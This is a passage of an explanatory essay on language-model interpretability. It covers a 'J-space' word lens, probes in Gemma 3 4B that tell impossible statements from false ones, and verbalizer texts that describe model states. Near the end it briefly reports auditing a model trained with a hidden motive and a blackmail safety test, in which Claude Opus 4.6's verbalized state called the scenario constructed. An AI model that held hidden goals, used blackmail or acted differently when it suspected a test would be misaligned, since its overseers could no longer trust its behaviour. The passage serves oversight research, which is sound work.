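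The averaging matters because in a single passage, a pattern might lead to the word "orange" for incidental reasons. A pattern that has this effect across many passages is more likely to be one the model can generally put into words.

An activation usually has only a few of these directions strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define "J-space" as the set of states formed by adding a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation can reveal things the model never writes. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. At one point in the middle of the copied sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

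J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, but it had a large effect on what the model reported. The researchers recorded the internal state associated with a concept, such as a particular sport, and split it into a part inside J-space and a part outside. The part inside made up only 6–7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of something in a category and name it, and tried to replace its choice with another item. Swapping the parts inside J-space put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the parts outside. Share of variance is therefore a poor guide to importance, which is another reason to interpret reconstruction scores cautiously.

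Models also use information that does not appear in J-space. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When the researchers asked it to continue the passage, it supplied an adjective, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens. When they asked what part of speech came next, "adjective" appeared while the model was reading the same passage. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a similar case in which a model seems to use the fact that a text is in Spanish both to report and reason about the language and to process it automatically. An intervention disrupts the reporting and reasoning but not the automatic processing.

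The lens results do not show that at least 90% of a model's internal state is beyond words. The lens covers only single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes two or more to write. More importantly, a model may be unable to report a state that others can describe. Most English speakers say "a big red box" and not "a red big box" without being able to state the rule they are following, but linguists can state it. Similarly, the model's use of the adjective was outside J-space when it continued the passage, but "adjective" is still the right word for what it was tracking.

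People may be able to describe much of the rest as well. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, who estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. A pole is a neuron's activity in one direction, positive or negative. Mowshowitz considers the work important but thinks some people have exaggerated what it shows. A label that gives only the main job would leave out the offshoots, so it would fit the neuron about as well as "bone" fits Fido's category.

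A word's appearance in the lens also does not show what the model represents. "Fake" might appear because the model takes a situation to be fake, has ruled this out, or is wondering whether it is. Chalmers's example of "kill" and "humans" raises the same problem, since a list of active words leaves out both the proposition and the model's attitude toward it.

### False, impossible and nonsensical

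Sometimes a model's internal state is hard to put into words because human labels divide things up differently from the model. An experiment from August 2026 looked for such a mismatch in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. It used five kinds of statement about each of 15 topics: true, false, improbable, impossible and semantically anomalous. For example, "Paris is in Italy" is false but could have been true, "this triangle has four sides" could not have been true, and "this triangle is jealous of Tuesday" hardly makes sense.

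When asked to classify the statements, the model called 12 of the 15 ordinary falsehoods contradictions, but its activations differed between the two kinds of statement. The researcher trained simple classifiers, called probes, to score the activations, and measured how well the scores separated two kinds of statement. A value of 1 means that every statement of one kind scored higher than every statement of the other, and 0.5 is chance level.

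| Probe | Statements compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Impossible and true | 0.93 |
| Truth | Impossible and false | 0.20 |
| Impossibility | Impossible and false | 1.00 |

If the model treated impossible statements as extremely false, the truth probe should have placed them further from the truth than ordinary falsehoods, but it scored 0.20, which is worse than guessing. A separate direction in the activations perfectly distinguished impossible statements from false ones, even on topics absent from the probe's training data. This direction was almost unrelated to the one for truth, but it partly overlapped with the one for semantic anomaly. Individual features that responded to impossible statements also tended to respond to anomalous ones, and rarely responded to ordinary falsehoods.

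The model therefore seems to put "this triangle has four sides" closer to "this triangle is jealous of Tuesday" than to "Paris is in Italy". No common English word covers just the first two kinds of sentence. "Nonsense" is close, but people also use it for plain falsehoods, and few philosophers would say that calling a triangle four-sided is meaningless in the way that calling it jealous is.

Other evidence also suggests that models don't place all statements on a single scale from true to false. Tests of 16 open models found that they represent truth and falsehood asymmetrically and have a third kind of signal that differs from both. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) reports a study of whether several models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, internally distinguish commonplace, improbable and impossible events. The study compared the models' activations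 for each kind of event, and the university concludes that the models have a basic understanding of the real world.

The Gemma experiment is too limited to establish what that model represents. It used only 15 topics and did not test how changing the activations affects the model's behaviour, so the overlap might reflect something simpler, such as how rarely people write either kind of sentence. The probes also started from human categories, so they could not show what the model has instead. Even if the grouping is real, people can describe it as covering statements that are impossible or make no sense, so it would be alien in at most the mildest of Eklund's grades.

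### Whether the texts express or describe

For some purposes, a roughly true text about a model's state is useful even if it does not express that state. For example, an auditor can learn from a text that a model is probably thinking about deceiving someone, even if the word "deceive" has connections that the model's state lacks. Anthropic had an AI auditor investigate a model that the company had trained to have a hidden motive. The auditor uncovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the verbalizer's texts, even without access to the training data behind it, and in less than 3% without the texts. Anthropic has also used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deploying them, but its researchers try to confirm findings from the texts by other methods before fully trusting them.

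Most of what a verbalizer writes at best describes a thought without expressing it. A typical text might say that a passage is a formal history, that a king's name is incomplete, and that the rest of the name should come next. A linguist could truthfully make the same remarks about someone halfway through reading the name, even if that reader was thinking only about the king.

Other texts look more like expressions. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned a secret it could have used for blackmail, but did not use it. The verbalizer's text included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The first person is not evidence that these words have the same content as the model's state, because the verbalizer wrote them, and it learned to write by imitating Claude's guesses about other texts. The model's state might have been closer to "stories like this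 are usually made up", or to a bare association with tests, and the same sentence might have led to an equally good reconstruction.

Human language is still more likely to express a language model's states than a dog's, because the model learned from human sentences. If a state prepares a model to end a line with "rabbit", the sentence "the line will end in 'rabbit'" may match the state's content quite closely. But the sentence could express either a plan or a prediction, and a thought log would have to record which one the state is.

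Researchers could also test whether a text captures the way a model represents something. Suppose the target model is reading about equilateral triangles and the verbalizer's text includes the phrase "equilateral triangles". The researchers could replace "equilateral" with "equiangular" and use the reconstructions from the two texts to alter the target's activation, as they did with the rabbit and the mouse. If the model then began to reason from the triangles' angles instead of their sides, that would be some evidence that the original word matched how the model represented them. If nothing changed, "equilateral" might only have identified which triangles the model was representing.
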